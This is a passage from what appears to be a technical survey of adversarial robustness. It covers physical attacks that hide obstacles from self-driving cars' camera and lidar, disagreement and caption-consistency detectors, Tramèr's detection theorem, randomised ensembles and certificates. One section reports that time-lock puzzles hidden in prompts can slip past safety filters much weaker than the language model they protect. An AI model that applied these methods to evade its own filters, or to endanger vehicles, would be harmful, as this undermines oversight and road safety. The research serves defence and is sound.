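Cao and colleagues tested the assumption that an attacker can't deceive all the sensors at once. If it were true, some fusion rule could always rely on a sensor that hadn't been deceived. They looked for one physical change that would affect both a camera and a laser scanner, and chose to alter an object's shape. A dent in a traffic cone moves the points that the laser measures and changes the cone's outline and shading in the image.

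Cao and colleagues started with a 3D model of an ordinary object, whose surface consists of flat faces joined at corner points, and used gradients to decide how to move the corners. They computed the gradients by simulating how each movement would change both the image and the laser points. The laser software groups points into cells, and because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, this step gives no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They also optimised the shape over many positions so that it would keep working as a car approached.

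The attack targeted the camera and laser detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems that merge the detectors' final results using fixed rules. It counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for merging their results could have recovered it. On 100 recorded street scenes, across all the software tested, the attack always succeeded with traffic cones and benches, and succeeded 91% to 97% of the time with toy cars large enough for a child to sit in.

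No corner of the cone moved more than 2 cm along any axis, and 105 people in an online study generally judged the altered cone to be as innocent as an ordinary one. The attack on one pair of detectors still succeeded 93% of the time when movement was limited to 1 cm, and 76% of the time when it was limited to 0.5 cm. Random dents of a similar size succeeded only 8% of the time, so dents alone do not explain the attack's success.

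Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the objects and tested them with real sensors. They also put the altered cone in front of an Apollo car in a driving simulator.

| Test | Sensors | Unaltered object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cm cube on a real road | Laser scanner on a car | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Cone on a miniature road | Camera and laser scanner | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
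| Cone in a simulator | Simulated camera and laser scanner | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

These tests don't fully demonstrate the attack, since no real car drove towards an altered object with both sensors running. The cube was tested only against the laser detector, in a version that Apollo has since replaced. The miniature road was about one-seventh scale, and its 20 positions were in the area where the unaltered cone was easiest to detect. Cao and colleagues also assumed a white-box attacker and did not test learned fusion or radar. They expected that radar might make the attack harder, but that it could still be possible because an object's shape also affects its radar reflections.

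A consistency check between the two detectors would have missed the successful attacks, because both detected nothing. Hiding an object is probably the easiest error to make consistent, since two empty outputs have no positions, sizes or labels that could conflict. The errors were easier to catch in the driving scenes that Chen and colleagues attacked, because the models detected false objects that didn't match.

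Inventing an object that is consistent across sensors should usually be harder, but the attacker can exploit what a sensor doesn't measure. Guesmi and Shafique describe a "frustum attack", which adds false laser points along the camera's line of sight to a real object, so the false object lines up with the real one in the image. A single camera measures distance poorly, so its image gives little reason to doubt the laser's reading.

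### Later objects

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, extended the attack to radar. They used two small, cheap objects of a single type to continuously hide a vehicle from a system that combined a laser scanner, a camera and a radar. Their experiments on a real vehicle testbed show that adding radar does not by itself rule out physical attacks.

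The attacker may not need the models' weights either. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit the text description of a pedestrian, for example by adding a bag. A generator turned each description into a 3D figure, which they inserted into recorded driving scenes. They queried two detectors, one using only camera images and one combining camera and laser data, and kept the edits that worked best. Each attack used 800 queries.

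Their results also let us calculate how often the detectors would have disagreed about the figure. If the detectors miss it at rates a and b, and both miss it at rate c, exactly one misses it at rate a + b − 2c. The last column below gives this rate.

| Attack aimed at | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss | Exactly one misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary figure) | 5% | 20% | 1% | 23% |
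| Camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% | 60% |
| Fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% | 75% |
| Both | 68% | 96% | 64% | 36% |

A disagreement detector would have flagged most of the attacks aimed at a single detector but only 36% of the joint attacks. It would also have flagged 23% of the ordinary figures, so an alarm would have been weak evidence of a joint attack.

The comparison is imperfect because the fusion detector also used the camera. A laser-only detector would provide a more independent check. The experiment was also a simulation covering 50 moments from ten scenes, and its ordinary figures were computer-generated, which may have made them harder to detect than real pedestrians. Still, the pattern resembles the one for image encoders.

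### Checking an image against its caption

A service that describes uploaded images has no second sensor, but it can check its own description. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, feed a model's caption to an image generator and compare the generated picture with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a car, the generator draws a car, which looks nothing like the original. The score is the average similarity over n encoders:

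S = (1/n) · Σₖ cos(Eₖ(original), Eₖ(generated))

where Eₖ is the vector that encoder k produces. A low score raises the alarm. In one test with ten encoders, S averaged about 0.67 for clean images and 0.40 for attacked ones. To make evasion harder, the system picks its generator and encoders at random for each image and adds slight noise to the encoders' weights.

On test sets in which half the images were clean, this randomised version classified 67% to 99% of images correctly, depending on the model and the static attack. Fares and colleagues also tested a plain disagreement detector, which gave each image to five vision-language models and raised an alarm if their answers differed. It classified only 57% to 70% of images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because the models describe even clean images differently.

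The system did very well in an adaptive test, but the test was weak. The attacker knew the whole system, averaged over its random choices, and used a small network to pass gradients through the caption. With a budget of 8/255, the detector was right about 95% of the time with three encoders and more than 98% with seven or more. But the test used only ten pairs of images and target captions. Even if the detector had caught all ten attacks, its true miss rate could plausibly have been as high as 26%. A static attack on the same captioning model did better, holding the detector to about 92% with ten encoders. By Tramèr and colleagues' rule, that suggests the adaptive attack was badly designed. It also combined its goals into a single weighted sum, an approach that Bryniarski and colleagues had improved on.

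The caption is also less independent than a radar signal, because the captioning model computes it from the attacked image. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the captioning model and all the encoders respond as they would to a car. The caption then mentions a car, the generator draws one, and the encoders rate the two pictures as similar. Evading the check therefore means attacking the captioning model and the encoders jointly, and the encoders in the adaptive test all belonged to the CLIP family. A caption written by the photographer would be better evidence, if the attacker couldn't change it.

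Running time is another limit. The full process took about 15 seconds per image, although using fewer generation steps cut this to 1.2 seconds with a small loss of accuracy.

### Checking over time

A moving car gets many chances to detect an object, but in Cao and colleagues' simulation, Apollo missed an altered cone in every frame of all 100 runs. Cao and colleagues had designed the cone's shape to evade detection from many positions, so the failures were strongly correlated. If the results had been independent, a cone that evaded both detectors 95% of the time at each position would have evaded them at 20 positions in a row only 36% of the time.

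A check over time can catch a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames or a car that jumps sideways, but it is much less likely to catch an object that no sensor has ever detected, because nothing appears to change. Tramèr and colleagues exploited the same weakness in a speech detector by attacking several lengths of a recording at once.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, that faking a moving car is harder because the attacker must keep up the deception over many frames. Modern laser scanners also make it difficult to place a false object within five metres. But if a false car further away appears to be moving into the vehicle's path, the software that predicts movement may forecast a collision and make the vehicle brake hard.

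### Disagreement without an attack

Cars carry different sensors because they fail in different conditions, so some disagreement is normal. Radar keeps working in fog, glare and darkness, when a camera may miss a pedestrian. A parked van may block one sensor's view but not another's. Small timing errors also cause disagreement. If two sensors record a car approaching at 30 metres per second a tenth of a second apart, their distances will differ by three metres. Even in good conditions, the laser detector in Cao and colleagues' road test missed the unaltered cube in 15 of 99 frames. If a camera had detected the cube every time, a check that flagged every disagreement would have raised 15 false alarms.

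These false alarms also come in clusters. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of frames in clear weather and 30% in fog, and 2% of driving takes place in fog. The average false positive rate is only about 0.7%, but 86% of the false alarms occur in fog. In fog, when the car most needs a second sensor, it would have to either ignore the check or stop driving.

Zhou and colleagues' formula would reduce the problem by allowing for uncertainty. In the earlier example, if fog raised the camera's uncertainty from 4 metres to 15, e would fall from 4 to 1.25 and might no longer trigger an alarm. But an attacker could get the same allowance by blurring the camera image. The formula also doesn't help when an attacked sensor gives a wrong reading with low uncertainty, which is why Zhou and colleagues recommend using both uncertainty and agreement.

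If a car's camera has become unreliable, it may be right for the car to slow down and rely more on radar, whether the cause is an attack or bad weather. Zhou and colleagues suggest adjusting each sensor's influence gradually, so that a false alarm would do less harm than if it triggered an emergency stop. An attacker could still cause delays, or blur the camera and then attack the radar that the car has started to rely on.

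### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would take a car with separate camera, lidar and radar detectors, add an alarm that goes off when they disagree, and let the attacker design physical objects to fool all three detectors without setting off the alarm. Some objects should hide an obstacle and others should create a false one, because one is probably harder than the other. The testers would need to report false alarms separately for clear weather, fog, rain and darkness.

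As with encoders, defenders should add sensors one at a time and measure how much the object's shape has to change to fool them all. If 2 cm dents are enough to fool all three, separate sensors add little protection against an informed attacker. If fooling the third sensor requires an object that any driver would notice, the defenders' case is much stronger.

The final tests should use a real car on a closed track. Zhang and colleagues caution that fooling one component does not necessarily harm the whole system, since later modules may correct the error. The testers should therefore count collisions and unnecessary stops as well as missed detections.

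## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying correctly under attack?

An attack that breaks one detector might fail against a better design. Tramèr's theorem, however, applies to every design, because it shows how to turn any robust detector into a robust classifier. Anyone who claims to have built a robust detector is therefore also claiming to have built a robust classifier, and researchers have a much better idea of how hard robust classification is.

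### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr starts with a detector that succeeds on an image x at budget ε, so it labels x correctly and makes no undetected mistake within ε, and uses it to build a classifier that always answers. Given a possibly attacked image x̂, the classifier takes these steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, report that label.
2. If it refuses, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and report the label of that image.
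3. If there is no such image, report a random label.

Suppose an attacker has changed x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector refuses x̂, a complete search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different image x′ first, but

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

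where d measures distance. So x′ is also within ε of the original, and a detector that succeeds on x can't accept x′ with a wrong label.

For example, a single colour value might be 120, with a budget of 8. If the attacker raises the value to 124, the search covers 120 to 128. All of these values are within 8 of the original, where the detector makes no undetected mistakes.

The classifier therefore succeeds at ε/2 on every image where the detector succeeds at ε. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 yields a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The proof uses only the detector's outputs, so it applies both to a single network and to an ensemble of 20 diverse encoders that rejects any input on which they disagree.

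### The converse, and error-correcting codes

A classifier that is robust at ε/2 also yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels the image, then searches within ε/2 of it for an image with a different label, and rejects the image if it finds one. If the detector accepted a wrongly labelled image x̂ at distance ε from x, every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have the same wrong label, including the image halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right, so the detector can't accept x̂.

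The resulting detector raises many false alarms. It rejects a clean image whenever some change within ε/2 would alter the label, so its accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy would become a detector that rejects or mislabels 21% of clean images.

Tramèr compares the theorem to a standard result about error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can handle errors. The simplest code sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver can tell there was an error, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But picking whichever of 000 and 111 is closer corrects the error only if a single bit flipped. If the sender sent 000 and two bits flipped to give 011, the receiver would wrongly decode it as 111. In general, a code that can detect a certain number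 of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr's classifier corrects an attacked image in much the same way, by moving to a nearby image that the detector accepts.

### A plausibility test for published detectors

Readers can use the theorem to check whether a detection result is believable. In 2022, a claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was hard to judge because detectors had no long-standing baseline. But it implies 90% robust classification at 4/255, well above the roughly 79% reached by the best classifier trained without external data.

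Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy directly, but Tramèr could often work out a lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + error rate on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of clean images, which implies robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10% at half the attack budget. The detector's evaluation used an adaptive attack, but probably a weak one.

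Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied 67% robust accuracy, while the comparison classifier reached 54% against perturbations of the same size. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 detectors designed for attacks that can change each colour value only by a limited amount.

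| Detector's budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Only the claim for the detector tested at 8/255 was in line with what classifiers could do. Most of the 14 papers used static attacks. Attackers later broke many of the detectors, which a reader could have predicted from the theorem without running an attack.

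The test requires a false positive rate and a miss rate measured at the same threshold, so it can't be applied to an AUC alone, such as the one reported for the driving system that compares an object detector with a segmenter.

Classifiers have improved since 2022. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026) compared in *VanillaBench*, the most robust scored 75.3% at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures. Interpolating between Tramèr's figures suggests that the 2022 classifier gained about 13 points when the budget fell from 8/255 to 4/255. A similar gain would put the new model at about 88% at 4/255, so a claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 would no longer imply a large improvement in robust classification.

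The new record should be treated with some caution because it relies on a modification that masks gradients. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the underlying model on 300 million synthetic images and reached 73.7%. *MeanSparse* (2024) later raised the score to 75.3% by modifying the network to block small internal variations. Attacks designed for this modification slightly lowered the robustness of modified models, but it stayed well above that of unmodified ones.

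There may also be a limit to how well any detector can do. Bartoldson and colleagues project that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% at 8/255. In a small study, they estimated that people would also get about 90%, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that beats people at 8/255, so a claim to have built such a detector would deserve suspicion however many encoders it used.

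### What the slow search leaves open

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use because it has to search the images near its input. With a budget of 4/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, which makes up to about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. Tramèr's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if every fast classifier is fragile.

Tramèr doubts that this gap helps defenders much. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and in 2022 robust classification seemed limited more by data than by computing power. Nobody knew how to make a classifier much more robust by letting it run for longer, so a detector that implied a slow robust classifier would be as surprising as one that implied a fast robust classifier. Some artificial tasks do have robust classifiers that no efficient method can find, and the theorem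 does not rule out detectors for those. But people recognise slightly altered photographs quickly, so an efficient method must exist for photographs.

Bartoldson and colleagues' later results partly support this view. More computing power during training helped, but so slowly that they estimated a classifier would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people on CIFAR-10, which would take 25,000 high-end processors roughly 3,000 years. However, these figures are for training, and Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation when it receives an image.

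The search doesn't always have to be exhaustive. Any accepted image within ε/2 will do, so the classifier becomes practical if gradient steps that lower the detector's suspicion score usually find one. Testers could try this on a new detector by altering test images by up to ε/2 and, whenever the detector rejects one, searching for an accepted image within ε/2 of it. If the accepted image has the right label, they have recovered the correct answer. If it has the wrong label, they have found an undetected attack within ε of the original. If the search finds nothing, the test is inconclusive.

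A certificate is a proof that no change within a budget can produce an undetected error, so comparing certified systems avoids the uncertainty about whether the attacks were too weak. One certified classifier that Tramèr cites guaranteed 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, and it was fast enough to run. In these systems, allowing refusals roughly doubled the budget at which similar accuracy could be guaranteed, as the theorem suggests.

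### Several sensors as one input

Tramèr's theorem holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance from x to x′ is never longer than the distance through a third point. The input can therefore be a set of readings from a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and the theorem's implications depend on how the defender measures the size of the attacker's changes.

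Suppose the attacker can alter every sensor's readings, within a separate budget for each. The distance between two sets of readings is then

d = max(d_camera/ε_camera, d_laser/ε_laser, d_radar/ε_radar)

and the attacker must keep d at or below 1. The theorem halves all the budgets together. A detector that withstands camera changes of 8/255, laser errors of 10 cm and radar errors of 2 metres, all at once, yields a classifier that withstands 4/255, 5 cm and 1 metre. Adding sensors doesn't avoid the theorem if the attacker can reach all of them.

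The result is more favourable to detection if the attacker can falsify some sensors completely but can't touch the others. The distance is then the number of falsified sensors. A detector that withstands any two falsified sensors yields a classifier that withstands any one, just as the three-bit code detects two flips and corrects one. But a detector that withstands only one falsified sensor yields no robust classifier, because the classifier would withstand only half a sensor's worth of change and any attack falsifies at least one whole sensor. Detection is easier here because two sensors are enough to reveal a conflict, but the defender needs a third to resolve it.

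The proof of the converse fails in the same case. It requires a point halfway between the original and the attacked input, and no such point exists when the two differ in only one sensor's readings.

The theorem also doesn't cover stickers and other patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. If one small patch changes a corner of an image and a second changes the opposite corner, no small patch covers both changes, so the triangle inequality fails. Tramèr left open whether a similar result holds for patches.

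### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Tramèr's theorem doesn't account for computing time and assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to an input. Work based on cryptography instead limits the computing power of both sides and lets the attacker send any input that looks ordinary to the defender.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender. Both can draw labelled examples of a classification task, and each is a circuit of limited size, which roughly means limited running time. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender labels them and decides whether the batch is an attack. To win, the attacker must cause many more errors than usual with a batch that the defender can hardly distinguish from ordinary inputs.

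Suppose circuits of size S can learn the task with a low error rate. Głuch and colleagues proved that at least one of three things must then exist:

| What exists | What it does | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The owner of an accurate model can produce ordinary-looking inputs that anyone who takes the model, but can't afford to train a new one, will get wrong | Owner S, others below about √S |
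| Adversarial defence | The defender publishes an accurate model and detects any batch that makes it err often | Defender about S, attackers below about √S |
| Transferable attack | The attacker produces ordinary-looking inputs that make every defender err often | Attacker S, defenders S |

Głuch and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this. A defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence, if one exists, against an attacker with a budget of T. Because of the square, the guarantee can require a very large amount of computation. One of the processors in Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate could perform 10¹⁵ operations in a few seconds, but 25,000 of them would need 3,000 years to perform the square of that number, 10³⁰. These figures are only illustrative because the theorem omits constant factors.

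In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), Gluch and Goldwasser began a related comparison between detecting attacks and mitigating them, which means limiting the harm without necessarily detecting anything. In October 2026, they rewrote the paper with Anastasiia Struss and retitled it *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). The new version shows that the watermark is unnecessary if one side has about the square of the other's resources. For every learnable classification task, the stronger side then has either a transferable attack or a defence.

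Their proof gives disagreement detectors some theoretical support. A defender's score is how often it labels the attacker's inputs correctly, plus how well it distinguishes them from ordinary inputs. If some mixture of defenders scores high against every attacker, that mixture can serve as a hidden checker for a published classifier. For each input, the system privately tosses a coin. It raises an alarm on heads if the checker flags the input as suspicious, and on tails if the checker's label differs from the classifier's. Since each input has only one correct label, any disagreement means that at least one of the two is wrong. The proof shows that a suitable checker exists but not how to find one, because it ranges over every possible circuit up to a certain size.

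This argument fails when a question has several correct answers, as when two different captions both fit the same photograph. Gluch and colleagues constructed an artificial task of this kind that has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence when the gap in resources is less than quadratic. A defender who does extra computation after seeing each input can still withstand the attacks. It is an open question whether a larger gap would ensure that every such task has either a transferable attack or a fixed defence.

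Gluch and colleagues' results don't conflict with Tramèr's. Tramèr asks whether a detector handles every small change to a given image. Gluch and colleagues limit both sides' computing power, allow any input, and judge alarms by their overall rate. Tramèr's search for a nearby accepted image therefore doesn't apply in their setting.

### What a transferable attack means for an ensemble

A transferable attack would defeat ensembles as well as single models. In the original theorem, the attack fools every defender of size S, including one that runs several models, compares their answers and refuses when they differ. If the whole system fits within S, no choice of architectures or training methods will help. The theorem therefore covers five models of size S/5, but not five models that each have size S.

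A transferable attack must fool every model and pass every test that the defender has the resources to run. This requirement is much stronger than the transfer measured in experiments. An image that fools three encoders and a commercial model might fail on a fourth encoder, or a simple statistical test might flag it.

Gluch and colleagues give an example that relies only on ordinary public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each normal input contains a label in plain text and an encrypted copy of it. The task is easy to learn because a model can read the plain label. The attacker encrypts one random label and puts a second random label beside it in plain text. The encrypted label counts as the correct one, so the defender, who can't read it, will be wrong about half the time. The two labels often conflict, which is what a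 disagreement detector looks for, but no efficient detector can detect the conflict because one of the labels is encrypted.

The same trick can add a transferable attack to any learning task, but only by attaching encrypted data to the inputs. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack is complex enough to yield a basic cryptographic tool, a pair of data sources that differ greatly but that circuits of limited size can't tell apart. Nobody has shown that ordinary photographs contain anything like this.

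No one has shown that a practical defence exists for photographs either. Głuch and colleagues proved that a defence exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, whenever the correct labels follow a rule from a class with limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, it is two when the inputs are points on a circle and the rules are straight lines through its centre. Large neural networks can represent such a wide range of rules that bounds based on VC dimension are usually uninformative for them.

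### Removing a fault without detecting it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a dishonest developer builds into a model. Earlier work showed that a developer can hide one so well that finding it would require breaking standard encryption. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a user can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. Tramèr's theorem suggests that a defender who can't detect an attack can't correct it either, but this isn't true of backdoors.

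Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and the user needs 27 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 60, and uses the program to compute 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. It returns 87 and 85, and the user has it add those to get 72. The program makes all three calculations correctly at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer, without learning which inputs trigger the fault.

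Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. They query the model at related random inputs, so the developer can't corrupt the answers without making the model visibly inaccurate. Randomised smoothing instead queries points close to the input, all of which the developer could have corrupted.

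There is no known way for a photograph encoder to meet these conditions. A sum can be split into other sums, but nobody knows how to label one photograph using the correct labels of several random ones. The attacker is also different, since most disagreement detectors assume an honest developer and an adversarial input.

### Filters much weaker than the model they protect

Cryptography also limits what fast detectors can do. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that inspect a prompt before it reaches a language model. It proves that for some models, an attacker can produce harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from ordinary ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are calculations that nobody can finish in less than a certain amount of time. A model with enough time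 can solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt, but the faster filter can't detect that the puzzle is there.

They have a similar result for filters that inspect the model's output, and it holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. But that proof constructs both the model and the definition of harm, and neither the model nor the filter can evaluate the harm directly.

Both proofs use specially built models to show that no filter that uses little compute can protect every possible model. This does not rule out such a filter working for a particular model. Ball and colleagues consider the result relevant to auditors, who may have to assess a model without seeing its weights. They also note that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect.

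The result for prompts doesn't apply to a disagreement detector whose modules each use about as much computation as the model they check. It is more worrying for a defender who saves money by checking a large vision-language model with a small encoder, because the large model may extract image information that the encoder can't.

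## What can randomised ensembles and certificates guarantee?

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one, so some researchers count a defence as robust only if it has a certificate, a proof that covers every change within the budget. For example, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) work on certificates in *MMCert* because adaptive attackers had broken most other defences. The simplest proofs about diverse modules come from a game with two classifiers.

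### The two-classifier game

Suppose an attacker wants to make a system mislabel a photograph of a dog and knows the weights of both its classifiers, A and B. One altered image fools A and another fools B, but no image within the budget fools both. If the defender always uses A, the attacker sends the image that fools A and always wins. Always using B fails in the same way. If the defender tosses a coin for each input, the attacker has to choose an image before the toss:

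| | Coin picks A | Coin picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends the image that fools A | Wrong | Right |
| Attacker sends the image that fools B | Right | Wrong |

Each image now succeeds half the time. If the defender instead uses A with probability α, the better image succeeds with probability max(α, 1 − α), which is lowest when α = 1/2.

A detector can do better by running both classifiers and comparing their answers. At least one of them is always right, so any wrong answer produces a disagreement and an alarm. Drawing a classifier at random five times takes more computation and works less well. All five draws pick the same classifier with probability 2 · (1/2)⁵, so the system misses the disagreement one time in 16, and in half of those cases it reports the wrong label. Random selection makes sense only when the system can run just one classifier or must always give an answer.

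The guarantee holds only if no image fools both classifiers, which is hard to check. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) proved that deciding whether a single permitted change fools every member of an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. They tested an exact checking program on small networks that classify digits and traffic signs.

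### Mixing classifiers at random

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (*Randomization matters*, 2020) studied a version of the game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. They proved that it has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, because whenever the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also proved that a random mixture of two classifiers can beat any fixed one. The defender finds the best attack on the fixed classifier, builds a second classifier that does as well as possible against that attack, and uses the second some of the time.

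In their experiment, the system used an adversarially trained classifier 80% of the time and a second classifier, trained on attacked images, 20% of the time. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for the first classifier alone. Others later broke this defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the second classifier had no robustness of its own, which makes 55% impossible. On the 42% of images where the first classifier withstands attack, the attacker can fool the second, so the mixture is right 80% of the time. On the other 58%, the attacker can fool the first, so the mixture is right at most 20% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore at most about 45%.

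*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. In one of its examples, the inputs lie on a line, with half at 0 under one label and the rest at −1 and +1 under the other. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. Two simple classifiers, with boundaries at −1/2 and +1/2, each get every input wrong under attack. Choosing between them by coin toss cuts the error rate from 100% to 75%, because the attacker has to guess which way to push the inputs at 0.

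One theorem establishes that, under mild conditions, the game between attacker and defender always has approximate equilibria when both sides randomise. The lowest error rate the defender can guarantee after publishing the probability of using each model equals the highest the attacker can force by committing to a strategy first. A defender who chooses the best probabilities therefore gains nothing by hiding them and needs to hide only which model is drawn each time. But the theorem doesn't establish how low the error rate will be.

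### How much random choice can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the classifiers' error rates under attack, and let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but never both with the same change. Choosing each classifier half the time gives an error rate of

η = ½ · (η₁ + η₂ − P)

This beats the better classifier only if P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. For example, an attacker might be able to fool each classifier on the same 50% of images, but on 20% of all images no single change fools both. Choosing a classifier at random lowers the error rate from 50% to 40%. A detector that compares both classifiers does better still, since an undetected error is possible only on the 30% of images where a single change fools both.

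For larger ensembles, with error rates ordered from lowest to highest, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that

min over k of (ηₖ / k) ≤ η ≤ the highest single error rate

so random choice is never worse than the worst member. With four equally robust members, it could at best cut the error rate to a quarter. In practice the gain is much smaller, because attacks transfer between members. A single adversarially trained network kept 48.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a random choice among four networks trained to complement one another kept 52.1%. If all four had matched the single network, the bound would have allowed about 87%.

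Averaging the members' scores does not have the same guarantee. Suppose the attacker can fool only A on half of the images and only B on the other half. A classifier that is right puts the correct label 1 point ahead, and one that is wrong puts a wrong label 10 points ahead. The average is wrong on every image, while picking a classifier at random gives the right label half the time and comparing the two classifiers' labels flags every attack. But on CIFAR-10, an averaged ensemble of four networks did as well as the random one, using four times as much computation.

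A defender may not need fresh randomness. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed majority vote over enough random settings, drawn once in advance, can replace a randomised classifier that is right clearly more than half the time under attack. The proof would require millions of settings for a CIFAR-10 image, but in their experiment, 11 networks with fixed random filters scored 63.0% under attack, against 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. The proof doesn't help the defender in the two-classifier game, because a random choice there is right exactly half the time.

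### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate for a single input. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and reports the label that the classifier f gives most often. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the reported label cannot change within a radius of

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

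The radius limits the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values, which range from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 · 2.56, or 0.64.

The proof works because altering the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. After a change of length d, the top label's share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.64 could lower it from 90% to 50% but no further. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with first deriving the best possible certificate of this type, in 2019. The defences described earlier that use random crops and rotations have no such proof.

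The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Sampling is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 photographs this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes each.

Other certificates avoid sampling by limiting how fast a network's scores can change. If the top label leads by m points and an input change of length 1 can reduce that lead by at most L points, no change shorter than m/L can alter the label. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks of this type, and the best result on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) was 49%.

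### A failed certificate as an alarm

A defender can refuse every input that lacks a certificate of radius at least r. If an attacker changes an image by at most r and the system accepts the result, the certificate guarantees that every image within r of the changed one has the same label, including the original. The attacker therefore can't change the label without the system refusing the input.

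If the original image also has a certificate of at least r, the protection extends to changes of almost 2r, because the two certified regions overlap. The same halfway-point argument linked detection to classification.

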